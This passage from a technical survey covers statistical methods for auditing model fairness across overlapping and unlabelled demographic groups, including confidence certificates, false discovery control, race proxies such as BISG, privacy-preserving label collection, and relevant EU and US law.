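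Even the best interval can't give a very small group a useful guarantee. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) tried to guarantee an error rate below 10% separately for each type of user request, such as checking a calendar. With Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 120 records per type even if the sample contains no errors. In one dataset, only the largest of eight types, with 167 records, got a guarantee by any method. The other seven had between 32 and 78 records. Showing that a group is worse off also requires a minimum group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calculates that if a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before a 5% test can show that it is worse off, even if every member is refused. Dividing the 5% among 48 groups raises that minimum to about 72.

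An auditor who wants a single certificate that the gap is within τ for every group on the list needs no correction for multiple testing. The auditor can test each group at the full δ and certify only if all of them pass. If some group's gap exceeds τ, a false certificate requires that group to pass its own test, which happens with probability at most δ. Certification is still difficult because every group has to pass, and with Hoeffding's inequality a group of 25 alone needs a margin of 24 points.

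The correction matters when the auditor certifies some groups and not others. In this case, *Certify, Report, or Refuse* applies the correction to the whole population and to every subgroup that someone has asked about. A subgroup that fails gets no certificate, but the other certificates remain valid because the probability calculation already covered all the statements together.

### Bootstrapping the largest error

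The union bound adds up the groups' error probabilities without accounting for how their errors are related. But "women" and "women over 25" share most of their records, so a sample that misrepresents one will usually misrepresent the other in the same direction. Cherian and Candès's audit method uses this overlap by estimating the likely size of the largest error across all groups.

The disparity for a group G is its average on some measure minus a target, such as the whole population's average. The auditor resamples the n records with replacement, recalculates every group's disparity, and notes how far each has moved from its value in the original sample. These movements serve as a proxy for the unknown distance between the sample and the population. The auditor could then record the largest movement, repeat the process several hundred times, and use the 95th percentile of these largest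 movements as a margin for all groups.

That doesn't work, because the smallest groups dominate the maximum. In a group of three people, changing one record moves the approval rate by 33 points. The percentile is then hard to estimate, and even an accurate one would impose the smallest group's margin on everyone. Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each movement by the group's share of the original sample and by its share of the resample before they take the maximum. If t* is the resulting percentile, the lower bound for a group is

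measured disparity − t* / (share of the sample)².

This bound is valid for all the groups together in large samples, but its margins are very wide for small groups. A group that makes up a quarter of the sample gets a margin 16 times as wide as the margin for the whole sample, while an ordinary confidence interval would be only twice as wide. Rescaling the movements before taking the maximum fixes this by making the margin inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary interval. The rescaling applies only down to a chosen share of the sample, 1% in the paper's examples, and for smaller groups the margin again grows with the inverse square of the group's size.

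A test of the method used simulated data in which a model's squared error rises steadily across a range of inputs. The groups were 55 overlapping intervals of that range, and the task was to certify those with an average error below 0.5. With 1,600 records and a stated confidence of 90%, the rescaled bounds certified 74% of the qualifying intervals, compared with 38% without rescaling. A simpler version, which returns only a yes or no for a tolerance chosen beforehand, had a success rate of 14.5% at 100 records and 70.9% at 1,600.

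All these guarantees are asymptotic, which Cherian and Candès prefer to a finite-sample bound that can only be conservative. They call the shortfall in small samples minimal, but that seems to understate it. The rescaled bounds should all have held at once in 90% of simulated audits, but did so in only 81% with 200 records and 88% with 1,600, so at 200 records they failed nearly twice as often as stated. The error rates quoted earlier for the yes-or-no certificates reached 17% at 400 records and fell to 9.5% at 1,600. They come from the hardest case, a model in which every interval lies at the threshold. In the simulation with rising error, the rate never went above 10.5%. Each figure comes from 200 trials, so 17% is clearly above the stated 10%, but the 12.5% at 800 records could be above it by chance.

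An auditor with several thousand records and heavily overlapping groups has good reason to prefer the bootstrap. For an auditor with a few hundred records, the union bound with exact intervals is a safer basis for a certificate.

### Flagging and the false discovery rate

When auditors want to find the groups that a model harms, controlling the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false flag, can be too strict. Cherian and Candès instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of flags that are false. At a rate of 10%, auditors who flag 20 groups can expect about two of the flags to be false. The rate is an average over possible audits, so a particular list may contain more false flags. If no group exceeds the tolerance, every flag is false and the two rates are equal.

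The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group, under the null hypothesis that the group's disparity is within the tolerance, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 48 groups and a 10% limit, the auditor compares the smallest with 0.1 × 1/48, or about 0.002, the tenth smallest with 0.1 × 10/48, or about 0.021, and so on. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that meets its own cut-off and flags that group and every group before it in the list, whereas a union bound would flag only the groups with p-values of at most about 0.002.

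The procedure needs some condition on how the p-values depend on each other. Cherian and Candès prove that it works in large samples for groups that don't overlap, and also for overlapping groups if the measure is yes-or-no, such as approval. Their proof requires a target known in advance, although they expect the result to hold when the auditor has to estimate it. In 1,000 trials on Californian census data, the false discovery rate for a task that met the conditions was 4.5% with 100 records and 2.1% with 1,600. These rates were well under the 10% limit because few groups were exactly at the tolerance.

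They then applied the method to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, grouped by race, sex and age. (The number of groups is 48 in the text but 58 in a figure caption.) They measured the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had labelled high-risk. The audit searched for groups whose rate was more than five percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. Among Black defendants, it found the disparity in the younger groups. It also flagged nearly every group under 25, regardless of race, which a comparison by race alone would not have shown.

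The same data give different results for precision, also called predictive value, the measure the makers of COMPAS had used to defend the score. The 1.87-point bound quoted earlier compares all Black defendants with all white defendants. Cherian and Candès also calculated simultaneous intervals for subgroups, which supported parity for several groups of Black defendants but not all. Young men tended to have higher predictive values. When they looked for groups with predictive values at least five points below average, they could flag women, women under 25 and white women under 25, for whom a high-risk label was therefore a weaker sign of reoffending.

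Later audits found similar results. In their February paper, Tang and colleagues used a one-point tolerance and flagged women under 25 and white defendants over 45 for low predictive value. In October, they found with 90% confidence that predictive value for white women under 25 was at least 15.4 points below average. All three audits use the same dataset, so their agreement is not replication. The October bounds are also pointwise, meaning that each has its own 10% failure probability, not adjusted for the number of groups. An audit using such bounds on 20 groups with no deficit would report two deficits on average. Some of the groups, including one of 27 people, are also so small that a large-sample approximation is doubtful.

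The October paper does correct for multiple groups in its simulations, which show how little an audit can find when groups are small. Tang and colleagues divided 1,000 records among 26 groups, or about 38 people each, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction with a 5% limit. When no group exceeded the tolerance, their formal test falsely flagged a group in at most 5% of audits, while the more sensitive early-warning tests did so in 18% to 90%. In one setting where half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, the formal test found 19% of those groups and the most sensitive test found 58%, but about 16% of the most sensitive test's flags were false on average.

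### Groups chosen after seeing the data

All the calculations so far assume that the auditor chose the groups before looking at the results. Kearns and colleagues illustrate the problem with choosing them afterward by taking the group of everyone the model misclassified. Any imperfect model is unfair to this group, whose error rate in the sample is 100% however good the model is, but that rate is no evidence of how the model will treat future applicants. An auditor who searches the data for the worst-looking group and then tests it as if it were the only candidate makes a milder version of the same mistake.

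One solution is to count every group the search could have picked. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) counts the groups that p yes-or-no attributes can define. A definition can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, so there are at most 3ᵖ groups. Ten attributes give 59,049, and the half-width for a group of 100 is then 0.27. The bound still holds if the auditor searches all of them and reports the worst.

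Some collections are infinite, such as all possible age ranges. The bound then depends on how many different groups the collection can pick out from the people in the sample. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this as the largest number of people from whom the collection can pick out every possible subset. Age ranges have a VC dimension of 2 because they can pick out every subset of two people with different ages, but no range contains the youngest and oldest of three people without the one in between. As a result, age ranges can pick out only 500,500 different non-empty groups from 1,000 people with distinct birth dates, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. A union bound over that many groups would give a half-width of 0.29 for a group of 100, and a rigorous bound is somewhat wider because the list of groups depends on the sample. The bootstrap of Cherian and Candès also covers any collection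 with a finite VC dimension. The collection of all possible groups has no such limit, which is why it contains the group of everyone the model misclassified.

The other solution is sample splitting. Cherian and Candès suggest using one part of the records to discover groups, for example by fitting a decision tree and treating each leaf as a group, and the rest to test them. The groups are then fixed before the auditor looks at the second part. But if the auditor splits the records in half, a group of 100 has only about 50 people left for testing. With five discovered groups, the half-width is 0.23, which is narrower than when searching every age range but wider than the 0.19 from testing a fixed list of 48 groups on all the records. Splitting is also better suited to flagging than to certifying, because it establishes nothing about groups that the auditor didn't discover in the first half.

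An auditor can check all of 48 groups, but searching a large collection is also a computational problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking a model against every group in a rich collection is as hard as a standard learning problem for which nobody expects an efficient general algorithm. In practice, ordinary learning methods often find the badly treated groups. If such a method finds a group, the auditor can measure its gap, but if it finds none, a badly treated group may still exist. A certificate therefore needs a search guaranteed to find the worst-treated group.

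Some results for very large collections of groups look better than the table above because they measure each group's gap multiplied by its share of the population. Kearns and colleagues, who use this criterion, note that a sample proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate averages for 2ᵈ groups to within ε. If a group makes up 1.25% of applicants and has a gap of 40 points, its weighted gap is half a point. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* repeats the objection that this weighting may leave small groups unprotected even when they are treated very unfairly.

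Němeček and colleagues' measure has the same property. It can compare each group's share of the approved applicants with its share of the refused ones. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, including everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants, that group is 2% of the refused applicants and 0% of the approved ones, a difference of only two points. The sample size their theorem requires grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but with five attributes and 1,000 applicants each approved and refused, the error allowance at 95% confidence is still 34 points.

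An auditor who can send test cases to the model, instead of relying on past decisions, may need fewer cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, choose the cases adaptively to estimate the largest gap in approval rates between any two of k separate groups. In their bound, halving the permitted error at most roughly doubles the number of queries, whereas it would quadruple the number needed with random sampling. The result holds for any distribution of applicants but, unlike the union bound, depends on the complexity of the class of models that includes the audited one.

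### Repairing a model for overlapping groups

Developers face the same statistical limits when they try to remove the gaps. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) observes that, as groups become finer, the uncertainty in each gap grows larger than the gap itself. A training method that penalizes every measured gap would then mostly be correcting noise. The paper therefore measures only the part of each gap that sampling variation cannot explain, and its training method applies little penalty where a likelihood-ratio statistic shows little evidence of a gap. The method does not yet correct for the number of groups, so if there are a few hundred, it will penalize some by chance.

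In *Fair Risk Control*, Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024) offer a repair with a finite-sample guarantee. It builds on multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right on average within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. For instance, about 70% of the women to whom a model assigns a 70% chance of repayment should repay, and the same should hold for people under 25 and for women under 25. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to other quantities, including false positive and false negative rates.

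The algorithm looks for any group whose average error exceeds the tolerance τ and slightly shifts the model's output for that group. Correcting the model for women also changes its results for people under 25, so the algorithm has to check the groups again after each correction. It eventually stops because every correction lowers an overall measure of error by at least a fixed amount, and that measure has a minimum. The number of corrections grows in proportion to 1/τ².

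To keep the guarantee valid, the algorithm uses fresh records at every step, so earlier corrections cannot have adapted to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the finished model then meets the tolerance for every group on the list. Halving the tolerance requires about 16 times as many records in total, because the number of steps and the sample needed for each step both grow with 1/τ². The sample for each step also grows with the complexity of the collection of groups. The guarantee weights errors by group size, so a tolerance of 0.001 still permits an average error of ten percentage points for a group that makes up 1% of the population.

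A group-blind lender faces a more basic obstacle, because a correction that applies only to women under 25 requires the model to have each applicant's sex and age when it makes a decision. The algorithm can use groups defined by inputs that the lender may lawfully consider, but correcting for protected groups would make the model group-aware.

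## Auditing when group labels are missing or guessed

An auditor who receives a lender's decisions without group labels cannot compare those decisions across groups. Most US consumer lenders don't hold the labels either, which is why Coots and colleagues had to infer them. Whether the law allows anyone to collect the labels depends on the country and the industry.

### What the law allows

EU data-protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, as special categories of personal data, which organizations may process only on narrow grounds. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act added a ground for providers of high-risk AI systems who need to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which also covers firms that use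 high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and the firm must meet six conditions. It must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also pseudonymize the labels, control access to them, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Read literally, the condition about other parties stops a firm from giving the labels to an outside auditor, but the auditor could still design the test for the firm to run.

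Article 4a allows the newly covered firms to test for bias but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but lawmakers have postponed this requirement. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

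US creditors may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a chapter of the FDIC's manual for bank examiners. Mortgages are the main exception, because a separate law requires lenders to collect applicants' race and ethnicity. For other loans, the Federal Reserve's 2003 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, kept the ban but created an exception for a "self-test", in which a lender checks its own compliance. The lender must tell applicants that they may decline to answer.

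The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes these rules, has since weakened the reason for testing. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in effect since July 21, removes disparate impact from the regulation and changes the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programs, but keeps the ban on asking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the statute. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the second suit to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer's (2026) announcement for the lawyers who brought the case.

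A different statute requires lenders to collect data on small-business loans, including the owners' race and sex, but the CFPB has narrowed that requirement too. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* reports that it now applies only to lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100. The CFPB expects lenders to comply from January 1, 2028.

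Employers face no comparable federal ban. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 told employers to keep records of hiring by sex, race and ethnic group, and many employers collect this information on a voluntary form that recruiters never see. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations. The law sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance forbids auditors to use inferred demographic data, and auditors leave applicants whose group is unknown out of the ratios.

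Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) report in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that insurance regulators contemplate the use of proxies when insurers lack real group labels, both in Colorado's draft testing rules and in a New York circular.

### What decisions without labels can reveal

Suppose half the applicants in an area belong to group A and the lender approves 40% of all applicants there. Group A's approval rate could be anywhere from 0%, if everyone approved belongs to group B, to 80%, if everyone approved belongs to group A. The gap between the groups could therefore be as large as 80 points in either direction.

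Statisticians call this a failure of identification, because different populations would produce exactly the same data. The problem is separate from sampling error. With 1,000 applicants and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality puts the area's true approval rate below 44.3%, so group A's rate could be as high as 88.6%. With a million applicants, the upper limit on group A's rate falls to 80.3%, but no number of applicants would bring it below 80%. A European firm could use the same argument to explain under Article 4a why other data would not be enough.

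Other information can narrow the range. Let w be group A's share of the applicants in an area and r the approval rate there. The share of applicants who both belong to group A and got approved lies between

max(0, w + r − 1) and min(w, r).

The share of applicants who are both in a group and approved can't exceed the group's share of applicants or the overall approval rate, whichever is smaller. If those two figures add up to more than 100%, some members of the group must have been approved. In an area where 95% of applicants belong to group A and the lender approves 40% of all applicants, group A's approval rate must lie between 36.8% and 42.1%, while group B's could be anything from 0% to 100%. Data from segregated areas can therefore put narrow bounds on the local majority's approval rate but not on the local minority's.

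Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, generalized this reasoning to any set of proxies, to several groups and to measures that involve outcomes. For approval rates, the auditor calculates the two limits for every combination of proxy values, averages them over the combinations, and divides by group A's share of all applicants. The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value inside them belongs to some population that fits the data, so no analysis can narrow them without a further assumption.

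Take a lender whose applicants come from three kinds of area.

| Area | Share of all applicants | Group A's share of the area | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Mixed | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Mostly B | 30% | 10% | 30% |

Group A's approval rate is between 24% and 68%, and the gap (A's rate minus B's) is between −32 and +56 percentage points. Without the breakdown by area, the same lender's gap could be from −80 to +80 points. The breakdown almost halves the range, but either group could still have the higher approval rate.

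To add confidence limits, the auditor computes an interval for each area's approval rate, dividing δ among the areas by the union bound, and then takes the worst case over all rates inside those intervals. With 3,000 applicants in total and δ = 0.05, the range for the gap widens to −42 to +66 points. This range is valid in finite samples if the composition of each area is known. That condition is doubtful because a census counts residents, and loan applicants may be a different mix.

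Equality of opportunity is even harder to audit, because the auditor would need to know group A's share of the people who would repay, and no census publishes that. In an area that is half group A, where half of all applicants would repay and the lender approves 80% of those who would repay, group A's true positive rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, apply the same idea to a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupations, while a census links occupation to ethnicity. They generate joint distributions of all three variables that agree with both sources and calculate the fairness measure under each. In 25,000 simulated scenarios with three yes-or-no variables, the range of results always contained the true value. This is nearly guaranteed when the two sources describe the same population, because the true distribution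 is then one of the candidates. But 24 of every 25 scenarios used deliberately mismatched sources, so the result also suggests some robustness.

They also suggest averaging over all the candidate distributions to get a single estimate. For the difference in approval rates, the average error was −0.2 points, which they describe as reasonably accurate. But the errors had a spread of 15 points, so individual estimates were often far off, and the average was small only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The bank's data also provide no evidence that the candidates are equally likely, as the averaging assumes. Finally, the simulations treat both data sources as exactly known, so an auditor with a finite sample would have to widen the ranges further.

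### Guessing from surnames and addresses

US auditors usually guess race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial composition of people with a given surname and updates it with the applicant's address. For surname s, area g and group r, the probability is

P(r ∣ s, g) = P(r ∣ s) · P(g ∣ r) / Σ P(r′ ∣ s) · P(g ∣ r′),

where the sum runs over all groups r′. Suppose 30% of people with some surname belong to group A, and an applicant's area is home to 0.4% of all members of group A but 0.1% of group B. The two products are 0.0012 and 0.0007, so the probability that the applicant belongs to group A rises from 30% to 63%. A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. Both assume that within a racial group, names tell nothing about addresses, which fails whenever relatives live near each other.

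The CFPB and the Justice Department relied on this kind of proxy in 2013, when they ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million over discriminatory loan prices. Republican congressional staff later called the method "junk science". The dispute was partly about how accurate the guesses are, but how the auditor uses the probabilities matters as much.

An auditor can assign each person to the most likely group, or assign a person to a group only if the probability of membership passes a threshold. The auditor can instead weight people by probability, so that the applicant above counts as 0.63 of a member of group A and 0.37 of a member of group B, or regress approval on the probability. These methods give widely different answers in the example with three areas, where the area is the only proxy.

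| Method | Estimated gap | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a group only above 80% probability | 20 points | When two separate errors happen to cancel |
| Weight by probability | 9.6 points | When neighbors from different groups have equal approval rates |
| Regress approval on probability | 25 points | When each group's approval rate is the same in every area |
| Sharp bounds | −32 to 56 points | Whenever the composition of the areas is right |

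Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness under unawareness*, worked out which way the first two methods err. With two groups, the error of the weighted estimate is

estimated gap − true gap = −E[Cov(A, Ŷ ∣ Z)] / (P(A) · P(B)),

where Z stands for the proxies, Ŷ for approval, and A equals 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if members of group A do better than otherwise similar neighbors from group B. Weighting then understates group A's advantage, because it gives neighbors with the same surname the same approval rate whatever their group. If the lender favors group B within each area, weighting overstates group A's advantage. The true gap in the example would be zero if group B's approval rate were about 16 points higher than group A's in every area, even though the weighted estimate has group A ahead by 9.6.

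Assigning groups causes two errors at once. Some people assigned to group A don't belong to it. And the members of group A whom the auditor finds are not typical of the group. Their approval rate differs from that of the whole group by

Cov(Â, Ŷ ∣ A = 1) / P(Â = 1 ∣ A = 1),

where Â = 1 means that the auditor assigned the person to group A. If Black applicants in mostly Black areas are poorer than Black applicants elsewhere, and white applicants in mostly white areas are richer than other white applicants, then a threshold selects the poorest of one group and the richest of the other, and the estimated gap is too large. Chen and colleagues also found the result highly sensitive to the threshold, which is an arbitrary choice.

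Xin and colleagues review tests of BISG on real loans. Two mortgage studies found that BISG exaggerated racial disparities, which fits this pattern of segregation and income. But a study of loan approvals that identified applicants' race from photographs found that the proxy understated the disparities.

The weighted average and the regression need nearly opposite assumptions. Weighting is correct if the proxies fully explain any link between group and approval, while the regression is correct if group fully explains any link between the proxies and approval. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, states the regression's assumptions in general form, with other variables held fixed. Under them, regressing on calibrated probabilities recovers the true difference between groups without any labels. But in the example both assumptions fit the three areas perfectly, so an auditor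 can't tell from the lender's decisions which one holds.

### Parity between guessed groups

A model can have no gap in approval rates between guessed groups and still have a large gap between the real ones. For example, if groups A and B each have 500 applicants and a proxy is right for 80% of each group, 100 applicants from A are wrongly guessed to be in B. If the model approves those 100, another 100 from A who were guessed correctly, and nobody from B, then both guessed groups have an approval rate of 20%, while the real rates are 40% for A and 0% for B.

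| | Guessed A | Guessed B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True members of A, approved | 160 of 400 | 10 of 100 | 170 of 500 (34%) |
| True members of B, approved | 90 of 100 | 240 of 400 | 330 of 500 (66%) |
| All applicants, approved | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | |

Approval rates are identical across the guessed groups but differ by 32 percentage points between the true groups. The proxy misclassifies the people who do unusually well or badly for their guessed group. A lender that adjusts its model until the guessed groups' approval rates match could still have this gap between the true groups.

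For two groups of equal size and a proxy that misclassifies a share e of each, the true gap can differ from the gap between the guessed groups by up to 2e. If the proxy is 95% accurate, the two gaps can differ by as much as 10 percentage points. To certify a five-point tolerance from guessed groups alone, the auditor would need an error rate below 2.5%, and an even lower one to allow for sampling error.

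Surname-and-address proxies are much less accurate than that. Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, assigning each voter to the likeliest group. The accuracies they report, 86.1% for white voters and 73.9% for Black voters, are the shares of people assigned to each group who belong to it. Of the 433,825 voters who reported being Black, the software identified only 65% and assigned 140,072, nearly a third, to the white group. With these error rates, a Black-white gap in a yes-or-no decision, calculated from guessed labels, could differ from the true gap by as much as 49 percentage points.

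That is a worst case, and in practice the errors may partly cancel. But no confidence interval calculated from guessed labels accounts for them.

### Proxy race in regression audits

Xin and colleagues studied what happens when a regulator uses guessed race in a regression of insurance prices. They matched voters in the 100 North Carolina postal areas with the most voters to average monthly car insurance premiums for a standard driver, by postal area, age and sex. Because they knew the voters' reported race, they could run the same regression with reported and guessed race.

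Based on reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Misclassification alone would shrink this gap by about a third, to $1.71. Among people guessed to be Black, 22% are white, which lowers the group's average to about $2.08 above the average for voters reported as white. Among people guessed to be white, 11% are Black, and together with smaller groups they raise the group's average to about $0.37 above the same baseline.

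The regression on guessed race nevertheless gave $3.42, well above the true figure. The premiums in this dataset depend on where a person lives, and so do the guesses. BIFSG tends to label a Black voter in a mostly white area as white and a white voter in a mostly Black area as Black, so the guessed groups follow neighborhood lines more closely than the real ones, and prices do too. For every 100 Black voters in an area beyond what the statewide share would predict, the software's count of Black voters overshot by about 22 more. (The paper defines this error with the opposite sign, but its intercepts match the statewide totals only in this direction.)

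Even after controlling for age, sex, local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimate for Black voters was $1.74 with reported race but $2.27 with guessed race. For Asian voters, the two estimates were almost equal, at $1.18.

The design probably exaggerates the amplification, because everyone of the same age and sex in a postal area has the same premium, while a real insurer's prices also vary with driving record and credit score. The design also suits probability weighting, since neighbors of the same age and sex pay the same premium regardless of race. Xin and colleagues tested only assignment to the most likely group, so their results are stronger evidence against that practice than against proxies in general. They recommend treating proxy-based tests as a diagnostic tool, which seems right for both assignment and weighting.

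Kurbucz looked at what assignment does to confidence intervals. Replacing a probability such as 0.63 with a definite label discards information, and in a regression that usually biases the estimate. The ordinary interval ignores the bias. In one simulated design, the interval from likeliest-group labels was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time. If the bias is ν times the standard error, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth with probability

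Φ(1.96 − ν) − Φ(−1.96 − ν)

in large samples, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A bias of one standard error reduces coverage to 83%. With four times as many records, the standard error halves while the bias stays the same, and coverage falls to 48%. An audit of a million guessed labels can therefore be more misleading than an audit of a thousand, because its interval is tighter around the wrong value.

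The auditor can estimate this loss of coverage before reporting anything, using only the probabilities, the outcomes and the control variables. The estimate is a useful warning against assigned labels, but it requires the probabilities to be calibrated and the group itself to explain the outcome differences. It also relies on large-sample theory, so it does not provide a finite-sample guarantee for certification.

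### Collecting labels for some people

Real labels for a random sample of applicants solve the identification problem. The auditor draws, say, 5,000 applicants at random from the lender's files, asks them to report their group, and applies the Hoeffding or exact certificate only to those who answer. If everyone answers truthfully, the guarantee is again finite-sample and distribution-free. But only labelled people count toward the roughly 3,500 per group that a five-point Hoeffding margin requires, even if the lender has a million unlabelled decisions.

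Proxies can make such a survey cheaper without weakening it. The auditor can invite more people from areas where the smaller group is common, as long as everyone has a known chance of selection and the calculation weights each answer by the inverse of that chance. Without the weights, the survey would over-represent minority applicants from segregated areas, which is the same selection that distorts guessed labels. The auditor can also estimate the gap from guessed labels on all records, measure that estimate's error on the labelled sample, and subtract it. This narrows the interval when the guesses are good. The usual interval for this method is valid only as the sample size grows without bound, so an auditor who wants a finite-sample certificate has to use a bound such as Hoeffding's instead.

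A trusted third party can hold the labels if applicants or regulators don't want the lender to see them. The lender sends its decisions to the third party, which matches them to the labels and returns only the counts for each group. Xin and colleagues consider such data intermediaries more reliable than proxies and point to UK government work on them. The counts support the same certificate as before if the intermediary's labels cover all the applicants or a random sample of them. If it has labels only for people who joined some scheme, the certificate covers only those people. Under Article 4a, a European firm would also need an arrangement in which the intermediary doesn't count as another party with access to the firm's data.

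Encrypted computation removes the need to trust a single holder of the group labels. Suppose applicants record 1 for group A and 0 for group B. An applicant in group A draws a random number between 0 and 999,999, say 738,204, and sends it to one server. A second server receives 261,797. The two numbers add up to 1,000,001, which becomes 1 when the sum wraps around at a million, but either number alone is random. The lender tells both servers which applicants it approved, and each server adds up its numbers for those applicants. Combined in the same way, the two totals give the number of approved applicants in group A, provided there are fewer than a million of them, and reveal nothing else about individuals as long as the servers don't collude. The auditor also needs the group A total for all applicants to calculate both groups' approval rates. Very small groups need extra protection, because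 the approval rate of a group with one applicant discloses that person's outcome.

Encryption doesn't change the counts or the safety margin the auditor gets. It also doesn't solve the problem of applicants who refuse to answer or lie.

Randomized answers protect people even from the party that collects them. Each applicant reports the true group with probability 75% and the other group with probability 25%, using a coin or an app that nobody else sees. If a share x of approved applicants belongs to group A, the expected share reporting A is

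0.75x + 0.25(1 − x),

so the auditor can solve for x. These labels are less accurate than BIFSG's were for the North Carolina voters, yet they support a finite-sample guarantee, because the error rate is known exactly and the random device takes no account of the lending decision. The price is a larger sample. The error in the estimate of x doubles, so the same precision takes four times as many respondents, and a small minority's approval rate requires even more because the random answers of the majority drown out its count.

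| Approach | What the auditor obtains | Finite-sample guarantee for the true gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports from a random sample | Counts by true group | Yes, if everyone answers |
| Third party or encrypted totals | The same counts, without seeing individual labels | Only if the labels cover everyone or a random sample |
| Randomized answers | Counts with a known error rate | Yes, with a larger sample |
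| Sharp bounds with confidence limits | A range for the gap | Yes, but usually too wide to certify |
| Guessed labels | Counts by guessed group | No |

### People who do not answer

Non-response brings back the identification problem. Suppose the auditor invites 2,000 applicants and 1,600 answer, 800 from each group, with half of each group approved, so the measured gap is zero. The lender's records show that it approved half of the 400 people who didn't answer, but not which groups they belong to. If the 200 it approved are all from group B and the 200 it refused are all from group A, the true rates in the sample are 40% for group A and 60% for group B. In this setting, every percentage point of non-response adds a point to the largest gap consistent with the data. Even 5% non-response uses up a five-point tolerance before the auditor has allowed for sampling error, and few voluntary surveys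 reach a 95% response rate.

The auditor can report these worst-case limits plus the sampling margin, which keeps the guarantee intact but will rarely support a certificate. Alternatively, the auditor can assume that within each group, approved and refused applicants are equally likely to answer. The respondents' approval rates are then unbiased, and the ordinary certificate applies to them. This holds even if one group answers less often than the other, although that group's sample will be smaller. The comparison can be biased if response rates depend on the decision differently in the two groups, for instance if refused applicants from group A are especially reluctant to help the lender.

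Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census survey data to compare several ways of repairing a model and recorded which one an audit would recommend. Hiding some or all of the group labels from the repair methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels but a new random seed, which also changed the sampled records, changed it more often, in 53.8%. The evaluation always used complete labels, so the experiment measured how stable the choice of repair is, not the error in a gap that an auditor calculates from incomplete labels.

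Asking for the label on the application form, before the lender decides, prevents the decision from influencing who answers. A trait such as distrust of lenders could still affect both the decision and whether the applicant answers. Because the lender knows every decision, the auditor can compare the approval rates of people who answered and people who did not. A large difference is a warning that the missing answers may bias the audit, but equal rates do not rule this out, since respondents and non-respondents in the example above both had an approval rate of exactly 50%.

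## Setting score thresholds with Neyman-Pearson order statistics

The certificates described so far check a finished model. A lender can also build a guarantee into the model by choosing its credit-score cut-off so that an error rate stays within a limit with high probability. The lender needs held-out records with known outcomes and a score for each applicant, which can come from any method.

### Capping one error rate

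Most classifiers are built to minimize total mistakes, so approving someone who will default counts the same as refusing someone who would repay. In Neyman-Pearson classification, the lender instead caps the rate of the more serious error at α and makes the other error as rare as possible within that cap. The literature calls the group in which the more serious error can occur "class 0". For a cautious lender, class 0 is the people who would default, and the more serious error is approving them. Predictive equality compares the rate of this error between groups.

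Suppose credit scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 for people who would default and on 2 for people who would repay, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. A cut-off of 1 makes the fewest mistakes, approving 16% of the defaulters and refusing 16% of the good borrowers. To approve only 5% of the defaulters, the lender has to raise the cut-off to about 1.65, and it then refuses 36% of the good borrowers.

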